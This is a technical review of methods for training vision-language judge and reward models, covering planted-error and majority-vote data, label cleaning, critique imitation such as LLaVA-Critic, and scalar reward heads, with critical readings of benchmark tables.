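That label assumes that changing a detail makes the response less accurate. However, the instructions don't require the new details to be false, and nobody compares the result with the image. If the model had described six cars on the toy train and then changed the number to the correct four, the edit would have improved the response and the label would be wrong. The assumption is usually safe because there are many more ways to get a detail wrong than right, but it becomes less safe the more errors the model makes in its first attempt.

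Changing a detail doesn't work well for short answers. If the model turns "A" into "D" on a multiple-choice question, the wrong answer may be too obvious to teach the judge anything. Lin and colleagues instead had the model answer each such question 16 times. They used the most common answer as the better response and a different answer, picked at random, as the worse one. They dropped the question unless at least five answers were identical. They call this majority voting, but five out of 16 isn't a majority, and a model can repeat the same mistake five times. The labels for these pairs measure how consistently the model gives an answer, which is only a rough guide to whether the answer is correct.

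The model then judged every pair and wrote its reasons. Lin and colleagues kept a judgement only if the model preferred the intended response in both orders. They fine-tuned the model on these judgements, used the improved judge to produce a new batch, and repeated this four times. The filter kept 19% of the data in the first round and 43% by the fourth. It reduces the effect of position bias but doesn't prove that the judge found the error, since a judge choosing at random would pick the intended response in both orders a quarter of the time.

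The table gives the results on two test sets of preference pairs, VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench, with some of the categories within each:

| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, average | 0.383 | 0.452 | 0.521 | 0.488 | 0.538 |
| General questions | 0.297 | 0.398 | 0.453 | 0.425 | 0.503 |
| Hallucination | 0.304 | 0.362 | 0.529 | 0.426 | 0.514 |
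| Reasoning | 0.549 | 0.596 | 0.580 | 0.612 | 0.596 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, average | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.521 | 0.538 | 0.539 |
| Short questions about images | 0.565 | 0.651 | 0.693 | 0.701 | 0.689 |
| Safety | 0.317 | 0.289 | 0.304 | 0.307 | 0.329 |

The final VL-RewardBench score is 0.51 in the abstract but 0.538 in the full results, and the three category scores also average 0.538. This is nearly the same as the 0.539 scored by Llama-3.2-90B, a model eight times the size. GPT-4o scored 0.624.

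The gain on VL-RewardBench is large, but the original model started low. It scored below the roughly 0.5 that guessing would give on pairs like these, and four rounds of training brought it slightly above that. On Multimodal RewardBench, the average rose by only four points, and most of that rise came from short questions about images.

The safety score hardly changed. At 0.329, the judge still picked the wrong response, or gave no usable verdict, about two-thirds of the time. Lin and colleagues attribute this to their data, because they never asked the model to write harmful or biased responses for the judge to reject. The range of images also mattered. Accuracy in picking the more correct response rose from 0.54 to 0.64 on pairs from VisIT-Bench but fell from 0.58 to 0.52 on pairs from NoCaps, a captioning benchmark with a wider variety of objects.

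Lin and colleagues also compared their most-common-answer method with one that used the correct answers from the original datasets. The judge trained with the correct answers did worse, even though correct answers should make better labels. In relative terms, the judge trained with the most common answers scored 8.6% higher on VL-RewardBench's reasoning questions and 9.5% higher on Multimodal RewardBench's short questions. Part of the reason was that it had more training data, because more judgements survived the filter. With equal amounts of data, the gap shrank but didn't close.

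They suspect that correct verdicts with bad reasons explain the rest. In their example, an image contains a long string of digits. Response A copies it with an extra digit, while Response B copies it correctly and adds that the text is purple and pixelated. The judge rightly chose B, but in its critique it praised the detail about the font and never mentioned A's extra digit. This is a weakness in the training data, but it doesn't explain the gap very well, because both methods check only the verdict and would accept a critique like this.

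Some evidence suggests that the judge's reasons did improve. In one training pair, one response described a double-decker bus as blue and the other described it as red. The first-round judge called both descriptions accurate and preferred the more detailed one. By the third round, the judge identified the bus as red and rejected the other description for getting the colour wrong. The researchers also compared a small sample of 20 examples without knowing which round each came from. They preferred the later reasoning in 55% and the earlier reasoning in 10%.

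The method's clearest advantage is its low cost. The whole process took about 400 hours of computing on H100 chips. Lin and colleagues estimate that equivalent data would cost $5,000 to $10,000 from GPT-4 and $500,000 to $1 million from human annotators. The estimate for human annotators is based on expensive annotation. At the 30 cents Sun and colleagues paid per preference, 100,000 preferences would cost $30,000, although workers at that price probably couldn't spend eight minutes on a question.

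Zhang and colleagues object to planted errors in general, arguing that a judge can learn to recognise edited text, a skill that is useless on ordinary responses. Lin and colleagues' instruction to preserve the style should make edits harder to recognise, and their judge's gains on outside test sets suggest that it learned more than how to spot edits. Zhang and colleagues did use POVID, a dataset built by planting errors, after cleaning it.

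### Removing noise and shortcuts

A judge can learn to recognise the strongest model's style instead of the quality of an answer. In MM-RLHF the same few models answer every question, and the strongest of them tends to win. If that model often opens with a summary, a judge can do well on the training data by favouring summaries. This bias is the superficial term Y_s in RLHF-V's formula. Careful annotators or a strong teacher would not remove it, because every label could be correct.

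Zhang and colleagues designed DT2IT-MRM, a method for training scalar reward models, partly to avoid this. For each question, they pick one model at random from a pool of six and have it write all the candidate responses. The better and worse responses then share a style, so the judge has to use some other difference to tell them apart.

GPT-5.2 acts as the teacher. It receives the reference answer, writes an answer of its own, and weights six criteria for the question: accuracy, helpfulness, completeness, language quality, creativity and ethics. It then scores every response from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and the overall score is the weighted average. For example, if the weights are 0.7 for accuracy, 0.3 for completeness and 0 for the rest, a description that scores 9 for accuracy and 6 for completeness gets 8.1 overall, and one that scores 4 and 9 gets 5.5.

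GPT-5.2 scores the responses twice, once with all of them in the same prompt and once with each on its own. Zhang and colleagues keep a pair only if the same response scores higher both times. This should remove pairs in which a response scored higher only because of its position in the prompt. The filter cut the dataset from 405,000 pairs to 337,000. Across three test sets, a judge trained on the smaller set was 78.7% accurate, compared with 76.9% for one trained on the full set.

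When all the responses to a question are good, the method adds noise to the image and has the same model answer again. This produces a worse answer in the same style, with errors that come from seeing the image poorly and are closer to natural mistakes than an edited detail would be. When all the responses are bad, a randomly chosen commercial model writes a better one using the reference answer. This brings back some of the style problem, because the better and worse responses in these pairs come from different models. Choosing among several commercial models makes style a less reliable clue to which response is better, but does not make it useless.

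Zhang and colleagues also used human judgements of generated pictures. Existing datasets record which of two pictures people preferred for a given text prompt. The researchers turned each record into a question about the two images, with "Image 1 is better than Image 2" and the reverse as the competing responses. This added 133,000 human-labelled pairs and brought the total to 470,000.

They then cleaned five public datasets, including VLFeedback, WildVision's votes and MM-RLHF, and added them to their own. The cleaning has three steps:

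1. Several existing reward models score each pair. Where they favour the response that the label marks as worse, Zhang and colleagues rank the pairs by the strength of the disagreement and reverse the label on the stronger half.
2. Their own reward model checks the pairs, and they keep those on which it agrees with the label.
3. Several vision-language models judge the remaining pairs in both orders. The majority decides the label, and tied pairs drop out.

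They retrain the reward model on the result and use it to clean the data again. The effect is easiest to see next to what happens without cleaning:

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF test set | All test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data only | 470,000 | 79.1% | 79.3% | 84.7% | 79.4% |
| Own data plus uncleaned public data | 942,000 | 77.9% | 74.2% | 92.9% | 75.5% |
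| Own data plus cleaned public data | 929,000 | 83.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% | 80.5% |

Doubling the data without cleaning it made the judge worse overall. With cleaning, the judge scored about one point higher than with the original data alone, and the whole gain came from VL-RewardBench and the small MM-RLHF test set. The judge trained on the uncleaned data did best on the MM-RLHF test set, probably because MM-RLHF's researchers drew that set from the same collection as the training pairs.

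A comparison of single datasets at equal size shows the same effect more strongly. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on 50,000 pairs from MM-RLHF and another on 50,000 of their own pairs, and did the same with 317,000 pairs for VLFeedback:

| Training data | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF, 50,000 pairs | 51.2% | 75.7% | 94.7% |
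| Zhang and colleagues, 50,000 pairs | 75.9% | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| VLFeedback, 317,000 pairs | 63.4% | 74.9% | 81.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 317,000 pairs | 77.9% | 79.1% | 80.6% |

The reward model trained on MM-RLHF's human labels was nearly perfect on pairs from its own source but close to guessing on VL-RewardBench. Training on human labels therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will agree with people on other datasets. The result doesn't show that the annotators judged badly, because the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the responses, and VL-RewardBench includes some labels by AI.

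Cleaning can also change what a label measures. A vote on WildVision records one user's preference, but the procedure may reverse it if several reward models strongly favour the other answer. The label then reflects the models' output instead. The procedure treats a careless click the same as an unusual but sincere preference. The higher scores suggest that many of the changes were improvements, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the effect of reversing labels separately from the other two steps.

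## How is a judge trained to imitate written critiques?

Supervised fine-tuning on examples that each contain a verdict and a critique can teach a vision-language model to judge answers. LLaVA-Critic established this approach in October 2024 and appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025. Xiong and colleagues trained it on 113,000 judgements covering 46,000 images. Its scores matched GPT-4o's fairly closely but people's much less closely. When comparing two answers, its larger version agreed with people about as often as GPT-4o did.

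### The 113,000 judgements

| Format | Source | Examples | Who gave the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Prompts from seven benchmarks | 72,800 | GPT-4o |
| Pairwise | VLFeedback, clear difference | 20,000 | GPT-4V |
| Pairwise | VLFeedback, ties | 5,000 | GPT-4V |
| Pairwise | LLaVA-RLHF | 9,400 | Crowdworkers |
| Pairwise | RLHF-V | 5,700 | Annotators who corrected the response |

People therefore supplied about 13% of the verdicts. GPT-4o wrote the reasons for all of them.

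For the pointwise examples, Xiong and colleagues took questions from eight existing training sets covering everyday photographs, text-heavy images, medical images and academic problems. Most of the responses came from the 12 models in VLFeedback. The judging instructions came from seven benchmarks that already used a GPT model as the judge. Some had relied on text-only GPT-4, so the researchers edited their prompts to direct the judge to the image. GPT-4o then wrote a score and reasons for each response. When a prompt required a reference answer, GPT-4o had usually written that too, so it was comparing other models' responses with its own.

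In two of the seven prompts, the judge sees two responses and has to say which is better. Xiong and colleagues still count these 16,500 examples as pointwise because one of the two responses always comes from the same reference model. This classification affects how to interpret their later comparison of pointwise and pairwise formats.

GPT-4V had already rated the responses in VLFeedback on three qualities. For pairs with a clear winner, Xiong and colleagues kept those whose average ratings differed by more than 0.6. A response rated 5, 4 and 5 (average 4.67) could be paired with one rated 4, 4 and 4, but a response rated 4, 4 and 5 (average 4.33) could not. For ties, they chose responses with identical ratings on all three qualities. The VLFeedback portion therefore has no pairs in which one response is only slightly better.

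Each pair received one of 30 prompt templates at random. Xiong, Wang and colleagues print two of them. One asks for an expert assessment of which response is better. The other lists five criteria, including accuracy about objects, helpfulness and ethics, and tells the judge to check the responses against a ground truth answer that the prompt doesn't contain. A pair's label didn't depend on which criteria the prompt listed, so this part of the data doesn't train the judge to change its verdict when the criteria change.

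GPT-4o received the human preference for each of these pairs and had to write reasons justifying it. This keeps the human verdicts intact, but GPT-4o also had to justify any label that was wrong.

### What the model learns to write

The two kinds of training example have the following parts, in order:

- **Pointwise:** image, question, response, reference answer if there is one, criteria → **score, reasons**
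- **Pairwise:** image, question, two responses, criteria → **preference, reasons**

The model receives everything before the arrow as input, and the training loss covers only what comes after it. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the judgement has T tokens, w_1 to w_T, the loss is

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln P(w_t | input, w_1, …, w_(t−1))

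Suppose the model is learning to reproduce the critique of the toy train, which contains the phrase "having four red cars". If it gives "four" a probability of 0.5 after "having", that token adds −ln(0.5), or 0.69, to the sum. Raising the probability to 0.9 lowers this to 0.11. The prompt contains the description that wrongly gives the train six cars, but the loss doesn't include its tokens, so the model doesn't learn to write such descriptions.

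This loss weights every token of the judgement equally. The pairwise critique of the train is about 90 words long, but its verdict depends on one letter, the "B" in its opening words, so most of the training signal comes from the wording of the reasons. The loss also ignores how far apart two scores are. If GPT-4o gave a response 9 out of 10, the loss penalises a prediction of 8 as much as a prediction of 2. The model can still learn that 8 and 9 are similar, but only from many examples.

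The prompt determines whether the score or the reasons come first. The order matters because a model writes from left to right, so reasons that follow a score can't affect it. The prompt for the train example, which Xiong and colleagues print in full, puts a few lines of explanation before a score from 0 to 100. Another prompt, for a description of a beach, puts the scores on the first line. GPT-4o wrote "10 9", where the 10 was the reference answer's automatic score, and then explained that the response had assumed things the image didn't show.

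The researchers started with LLaVA-OneVision, a later open model from the LLaVA family, in versions with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. They went through the data once in batches of 32, for about 3,500 updates. They used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, a small value that limits how much each update changes the model.

The training mostly preserved the 7-billion-parameter model's ability to answer questions. Its score rose from 3.19 to 3.45 on MMHal, a test for hallucinations, but fell from 61.7 to 58.9 on MMStar, a general benchmark.

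### Agreement with GPT-4o and with people

Xiong and colleagues compared the judge's scores with GPT-4o's, and its scores and pairwise choices with people's. The GPT-4o comparison used 14,174 responses from 13 models to the kinds of prompts used in training. The human comparison used 7,756 scored responses and 5,719 pairs from the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* test, plus 2,000 pairs from WildVision's public votes. The scoring columns below give the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores have a perfect increasing linear relationship and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The pairwise columns leave out ties.

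| Judge | GPT-4o's scores | People's scores | People's choices, *MLLM-as-a-Judge* | People's choices, WildVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0.364 | 0.151 | 55.0% | 64.0% |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 0.732 | 0.314 | 68.9% | 72.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 0.634 | 0.287 | 70.1% | 70.8% |
| LLaVA-Critic 72B | 0.754 | 0.393 | 71.5% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.439 | 73.6% | 73.4% |

Training doubled the smaller model's correlation with both GPT-4o and people, but from very different starting points. The two columns use different questions and prompts, so the choice of target may not explain the whole gap between 0.732 and 0.314. A model that copied GPT-4o perfectly would match GPT-4o's own correlation with people, 0.439, so that figure is a better guide to what imitation could achieve. The 72-billion-parameter judge's correlation with people is about nine-tenths of that, so most of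 its remaining disagreement with people is also present in GPT-4o.

Part of the improvement probably comes from using more of the scale. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model gave many responses the same score, such as 6 on MMHal. LLaVA-Critic spread its scores much as GPT-4o did. Training also brought its ranking of the 13 models closer to GPT-4o's, raising Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, from 0.603 to 0.911. Averaging over many responses cancels out errors on individual ones, so a judge can rank models well and still be unreliable about a particular answer.

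On the WildVision pairs, LLaVA-Critic 72B was 0.2 percentage points ahead of GPT-4o, which is within the sampling error of about one point for 2,000 pairs. With tied pairs included, GPT-4o was slightly ahead, at 61.7% against 60.5%. The 72B model gained only 2.8 points from training, compared with 8.2 for the smaller model, because it could already compare responses fairly well.

Xiong and colleagues rebuilt the human test from *MLLM-as-a-Judge* because its creators had not released their full evaluation code. GPT-4V matched 71.7% of people's choices in the rebuilt test, down from 77.3% in the original. On pairs about charts, its agreement fell from 84.9% to 49.5%, so the chart portion may not be measuring the same thing. The figures in the table all come from the rebuilt test, so they can be compared with one another but not with the original results.

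Training changed the verdict in one example, where the image is a handwritten seven. One response calls it a seven and the other a sketch of a cross. LLaVA-OneVision 7B preferred the cross and wrote that the image showed one. LLaVA-Critic 7B preferred the seven, as the human annotator had, and wrote that the cross didn't match the image. A single example can't establish that the judge now uses the image more, since it might instead have learned which kinds of response people tend to choose.

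The same training data produced quite different judges from different starting models:

| Starting model | People's scores, before | People's scores, after | People's choices, before | People's choices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 7B | 0.158 | 0.228 | 57.6% | 65.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 0.198 | 0.272 | 58.6% | 67.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0.151 | 0.314 | 55.0% | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 0.287 | 0.393 | 70.1% | 71.5% |

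LLaVA-OneVision 7B judged slightly worse than LLaVA-v1.5 before training and much better afterward, so a model's initial judging ability is a poor predictor of how much it will learn. The starting model also explains most of LLaVA-Critic's lead over Prometheus-Vision. Prometheus-Vision used LLaVA-v1.5 7B and reached a correlation of 0.213 with people's scores, and the same model reached only 0.228 when trained on LLaVA-Critic's data. The clearer difference is that Prometheus-Vision couldn't follow the instructions for comparing two responses.

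Later work found a weakness that may come from the random pairing of labels and criteria. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) had nine doctoral students compare responses on one criterion at a time. In 315 of the 425 cases, at least two criteria favoured different responses, as when one response is more complete but the other contains fewer errors. The judges tested included LLaVA-Critic and other models trained on overall preferences. This training had made them better at judging whether a response was grounded in the image, but it didn't help much with other criteria. A judge that has seen the same label under many different instructions could easily learn to give its overall preference whatever the instructions ask for.

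### Do scores and comparisons help each other?

Xiong and colleagues also trained the 7-billion model on parts of the data and tested each version against people's judgements in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*:

| Training data | Examples | People's scores | People's choices, with ties | People's choices, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.151 | 42.6% | 55.0% |
| Pointwise only | 72,800 | 0.311 | 54.3% | 66.4% |
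| Pairwise only | 40,100 | 0.249 | 54.1% | 65.9% |
| Both, without tied pairs | 107,900 | 0.312 | 55.2% | 68.3% |
| All | 112,900 | 0.314 | 55.6% | 68.9% |

They conclude that the two formats are "mutually beneficial". The table supports this for comparing but hardly at all for scoring. Adding the pairs to the pointwise data raised accuracy without ties by 2.5 points, more than the error of about one point expected for a sample of this size, but raised the correlation with people's scores by only 0.003, well within the error. Adding the pointwise data to the pairs improved both results but also nearly tripled the number of examples. An experiment with equal totals, such as 40,000 scores, 40,000 pairs, and 20,000 of each, would separate the effect of mixing the formats from that of adding data.

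An early version of LLaVA-Critic was trained on 53,000 examples, of which 42,000 were pointwise and 11,000 pairwise. Although it had fewer examples than the pointwise-only model, it matched that model on scoring, at 0.312, and did slightly better on pairs, at 67.5% against 66.4%. The difference is small, but it suggests that the benefit of pairwise examples doesn't come only from having more data. Adding the rest of the data more than doubled the number of examples but raised accuracy on pairs by only 1.4 points.

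Their second conclusion is that learning to score helps with comparing more than learning to compare helps with scoring. They explain this by noting that a pairwise verdict leaves out how good either response is. Pointwise data alone provided 82% of the full improvement in comparing (11.4 points out of 13.9), while pairwise data alone provided 60% of the full improvement in scoring (0.098 out of 0.163). This agrees with their conclusion, but there were almost twice as many pointwise examples, and at least 16,500 of them asked the judge to compare two responses, so the "pointwise only" model had also practised comparing. Their explanation is still plausible.

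Xiong and colleagues also credit the 5,000 ties with keeping the judge from overweighting minor differences. Adding them raised accuracy by 0.4 points when the evaluation included ties and by 0.6 when it excluded them, but both gains are too small to distinguish from chance.

Training on text offers a cleaner test of when comparisons help a judge to score. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, trained judges to decide whether a response met a criterion, such as containing no hallucination. For each labelled response, a second model wrote another response to the same question that should get the opposite label, while keeping the style, length and topic similar. A third model checked the pair in both orders. The judge, based on the open model Qwen3-8B, then learned from the original labels and the new pairs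 together. The table gives its average F1 score over six criteria, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and false alarms:

| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairwise only | 75.9 |
| Separate judges, merged | 86.6 |
| Pointwise only | 87.9 |
| Both together | 90.4 |

Training on the pairs alone was almost useless, but adding them to pointwise training improved the judge by 2.5 points. This gain doesn't come simply from having more data, because merging, which means training one judge on each format and averaging their weights, used the same pairs and still did worse than pointwise training alone.

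Merging had previously worked better than joint training for Prometheus 2, a text judge that can both score and compare. Zangooei and colleagues explain the different results with an approximation. Suppose that one weight in the model has a best value θ_s for scoring and θ_c for comparing. Let h_s and h_c be the curvature of each loss, meaning how steeply it rises as the weight moves away from its best value, and let w be the share of pointwise examples. Joint training then settles at

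θ = (w·h_s·θ_s + (1 − w)·h_c·θ_c) / (w·h_s + (1 − w)·h_c)

If θ_s is 0, θ_c is 1 and w is one half, merging the two judges gives 0.5 whatever the curvatures are. But if scoring depends heavily on this weight and comparing hardly does, with h_s at 9 and h_c at 1, joint training gives 0.1, which is near the best value for scoring. If only comparing depended on the weight, joint training would set it near θ_c.

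So pairs help a scoring judge most when the best setting for the pairs also scores well, and when the pairs show exactly where a response starts to meet the criterion. Zangooei and colleagues built their pairs to do this. Pairs collected separately are likely to have a different best setting, and then merging separately trained judges works better because it averages out errors the judges don't share. LLaVA-Critic's pairs and scores mostly come from different questions and annotators, so it more closely resembles Prometheus 2. This account would predict LLaVA-Critic's small gain in scoring, although the text experiment used yes-or-no labels and tested only scoring.

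Having both formats in one judge is useful even if they don't help each other in training. *VL-RewardBench* (2024) tested LLaVA-Critic's published weights on its own difficult preference pairs, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The judge picked the right response 52.9% of the time when it scored the responses separately and 47.4% of the time when it compared them directly. Training had raised these accuracies by 14.7 and 9.2 points, respectively. Scoring was 9.1 points more accurate than comparing on hallucinations, but comparing was more accurate on reasoning, where it reached 60.0%.

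### UnifiedReward and judging several tasks

LLaVA-Critic judges only text about images. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, trained UnifiedReward to judge generated pictures and videos as well. It starts from the same LLaVA-OneVision 7B and learns from about 236,000 examples:

| Task | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about images | 25,000 | 25,000 |
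| Answers about videos | 17,000 | 34,000 |
| Generated images | 36,000 | 32,700 |
| Generated videos | 10,000 | 56,600 |

All 50,000 of UnifiedReward's examples of answers about images come from LLaVA-Critic's data. Wang and colleagues write pairwise verdicts as a standard sentence saying that one response, image or video is better than the other. They keep each source's scoring scale and adapt the prompt to match. UnifiedReward learns to write reasons where a source includes them, and otherwise learns only the verdict. As with LLaVA-Critic, the loss covers only the judge's output.

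Wang and colleagues argue that the tasks reinforce one another. Deciding whether a picture matches its caption, for instance, requires some of the same skills as deciding whether a caption matches its picture. They trained several versions on different mixtures and tested them on VL-RewardBench, which contains only answers about images:

| Training data | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29.6% |
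| Answers about images | 50,000 | 47.4% |
| The same examples, with as many updates as the full model | 50,000 | 49.0% |
| 10,000 from each task | 40,000 | 58.1% |
| 30,000 from each task | 120,000 | 61.8% |
| Everything | 236,000 | 66.1% |

Wang and colleagues offer the version with extra updates as proof that the gain doesn't just come from more training, but it only shows that repeating the same examples isn't enough. Training on 236,000 examples of any one task might have worked as well. The version with 10,000 examples per task is better evidence. It had fewer examples in total than the version trained only on answers about images, and a fifth as many examples of the tested task, yet it scored nearly 11 points higher. Variety clearly helped here, but the other tasks also added more human judgements, so the source of the labels may account for some of the gain.

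From the version trained on answers about images to the full model, accuracy rose much more on hallucinations (from 38.3% to 78.4%) than on reasoning (from 54.5% to 60.5%). One possible reason is that some of the data on generated pictures records whether each element of a caption appears in the picture. Checking for those elements is similar to checking a description for invented objects.

The experiments vary the tasks but not the format of the judgements, so they don't show whether learning to score improves comparing, or the reverse. They do show a benefit from using both kinds of judgement after training. To choose training data for an image generator, UnifiedReward first compared ten pictures in five pairs, then scored all ten. The generator learned from the highest-scoring winner and the lowest-scoring loser. This takes 15 judgements, whereas comparing every pair in both orders would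 take 90. On PickScore, an automatic measure of how much people would like a picture, the generator reached 68.3 with this method, 62.9 with comparisons alone and 60.9 with scores alone.

A newer starting model improved UnifiedReward further, though by less than the additional tasks had. Trained the same way from Qwen2.5-VL 7B instead of LLaVA-OneVision, it scored 77.7% on VL-RewardBench, and even the 3-billion-parameter version scored 72.8%. These results leave open how much imitation can still add as starting models improve.

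Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, conclude that the benefit of adding more openly available pairs "has largely plateaued". They fine-tuned several models on the same 142,000 pairs, with verdicts but no reasons:

| Starting model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | M-JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
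| LLaVA-v1.6 7B | 39.9% → 72.6% | 57.0% → 62.3% | 45.7% → 44.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 63.9% → 77.2% | 65.7% → 65.4% | 50.8% → 53.5% |

M-JudgeBench is their own test, with 3,712 pairs that include long but wrong reasoning and correct answers with mistakes in the reasoning. The newer model gained nothing on Multimodal RewardBench and little on M-JudgeBench, but it gained 13 points on VL-RewardBench, so progress has not plateaued on every test. The comparison between the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B and UnifiedReward also depends on the test. Qwen3-VL scored higher on M-JudgeBench (50.8% against 48.0%) but much lower on VL-RewardBench (63.9% against 75.9%).

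The kind of example mattered more than the number. Chen and colleagues added 13,000 pairs in which correct and incorrect reasoning varied in length, so that the judge couldn't rely on length to pick the better response. This raised Qwen3-VL 8B's score on M-JudgeBench from 53.5% to 57.5%, while its scores on the other two tests barely changed.

The training method may also limit what a judge learns from its data. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 71.8 on the MM-RLHF test before training, between 71.5 and 72.9 after supervised fine-tuning, and 74.7 after reinforcement learning. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes UnifiedReward's successor, UnifiedReward-Think, which is also trained with reinforcement learning and reasons at length before giving a verdict.

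## Does a judge need to write reasons, or can it output only a number?

A system that keeps the best of several answers, or rewards a policy model, uses the judge's verdict but not its critique. A scalar reward model outputs only a number for each answer. These models are faster than judges that write reasons, and on some tests they are at least as accurate. But a user can't read why one answer scored higher, and may not be able to change the criteria by rewriting the prompt.

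### Replacing words with a number

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state, which it updates layer by layer. An output layer then converts the latest token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To make a scalar reward model, developers replace this layer with one that produces a single number, usually called a head. The simplest head multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight and adds up the results:

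r = w · h

*InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced IXC-2.5-Reward, an early open example of a judge that outputs only a number. It has 7 billion parameters. Its head computes the score from the average hidden state of all the tokens in the question and response. Other models use only the last token's hidden state, which can draw on everything before it.

The training data consists of preference pairs. The model scores each response in a pair separately, and training with the Bradley-Terry loss raises the preferred response's score relative to the other.

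Although the model learns from comparisons, once trained it works as a pointwise judge, scoring one response at a time, so it has no position bias.

However, training never compares answers to different questions, so nothing puts their scores on a common scale. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that adding a different constant to each prompt's scores wouldn't change the loss. Zang and colleagues found that average scores differed between types of task. An answer about a chart that scores 2.1 therefore isn't necessarily better than an answer about a photograph that scores 1.4. The scores may still carry some absolute information, since Zang and colleagues also used low scores to find faulty training examples, such as empty answers and questions that didn't match the image.

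On VL-RewardBench, the scalar model IXC-2.5-Reward and GPT-4o, which writes its verdicts, both picked the right response in 65.8% of pairs. IXC-2.5-Reward led by 84.7% to 49.1% on general questions but trailed by about 5 points on hallucinations and 8 on reasoning. Zang and colleagues say it led because judges that write their verdicts often declare ties on general questions. A scalar model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score. But avoiding ties doesn't explain why IXC-2.5-Reward usually picks the right response on these questions.

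### Output layer, data and backbone

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, tested the parts of a scalar reward model one at a time. They began with Qwen2.5-VL 7B and about 200,000 pairs from sources including MM-RLHF and VLFeedback, and tried several heads:

| Head | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF test set |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 71.2% | 87.1% |
| Two layers, no activation function | 71.7% | 90.0% |
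| Two layers, Tanh | 74.8% | 90.1% |
| Two layers, SiLU | 76.5% | 92.9% |
| Three layers, SiLU | 71.4% | 90.6% |
| Four layers, SiLU | 69.1% | 88.2% |
| Five layers, SiLU | 73.5% | 88.8% |

Tanh and SiLU are activation functions, which let a head learn more than a weighted sum. Without one, two layers can express only what a single layer can. The 2.9-point gap between the first two rows on the MM-RLHF test must therefore come from the training process or chance, so smaller differences in the table don't mean much. The two-layer SiLU head leads the single layer by more than 5 points on both tests, but the advantage may not carry over to other models. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two designs on a different backbone, the vision-language model underneath the head, and they averaged 64.8% and 64.0% over six tests.

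The training data made a bigger difference. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model on each of eleven datasets, and some of the best results on Multimodal RewardBench came from pairs with no images at all:

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench, all | VL-RewardBench, hallucination | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V, images | 83,000 | 73.2% | 92.4% | 65.3% |
| MMPR, images | 2 million | 78.7% | 95.5% | 69.8% |
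| Olmo-2, text only | 378,000 | 59.8% | 57.6% | 71.4% |
| Tulu-3, text only | 65,000 | 55.1% | 60.4% | 70.1% |

Zhang and colleagues credit the safety and mathematics examples in the text datasets. The model learned little from these pairs about hallucinations, where it did only slightly better than guessing.

IXC-2.5-Reward, the final BaseReward model and the models in *You Only Judge Once* all used RLAIF-V in training, so some of their accuracy on VL-RewardBench may come from familiar examples. Li and colleagues found that 326 of the benchmark's 1,247 pairs overlap with that dataset. Models they fine-tuned on RLAIF-V were about 80% accurate on the overlapping pairs, compared with 60% to 64% for models that had never seen the data. On the other pairs, the fine-tuned models had no advantage.

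Larger backbones scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased. The average over three multimodal tests was 77.9% for Qwen2.5-VL 3B, 80.2% for the 7B version and 81.1% for the 32B version. Model family mattered more on some tests. Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 93.5% on the MM-RLHF test and InternVL3 8B scored 83.7%, but InternVL3 did better on text tests.

The final BaseReward model uses the 7B backbone with the two-layer SiLU head and was trained on 2.8 million pairs from seven datasets, four of them text only. It scored 82.2% on VL-RewardBench, 91.8% on the MM-RLHF test and 72.8% on Multimodal RewardBench.

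### Do reasons improve the verdict?

Zhang and colleagues also trained several kinds of judge on the same pairs. Some wrote reasons and some didn't, which makes this a fairly direct test of whether reasons help:

| Judge | VL-RewardBench, category average | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 75.6% | 64.5% |
| Writes a critique, then a head scores it | 62.8% | 63.9% |
| Writes only "1" or "2" | 73.1% | 69.3% |
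| Writes long reasoning, then a verdict | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 82.2% |

Among the judges that wrote a verdict and had no reinforcement learning, long reasoning lowered accuracy by 9 points on VL-RewardBench and raised it by 3 on Multimodal RewardBench. So reasons do not always help, at least when a judge learns them by imitation. GPT-4o wrote the training critiques, and Zhang and colleagues say that a judge that scores its own critique depends heavily on the quality of the critiques it was trained on. The original version of that design, which learned from human-annotated critiques, did slightly better.

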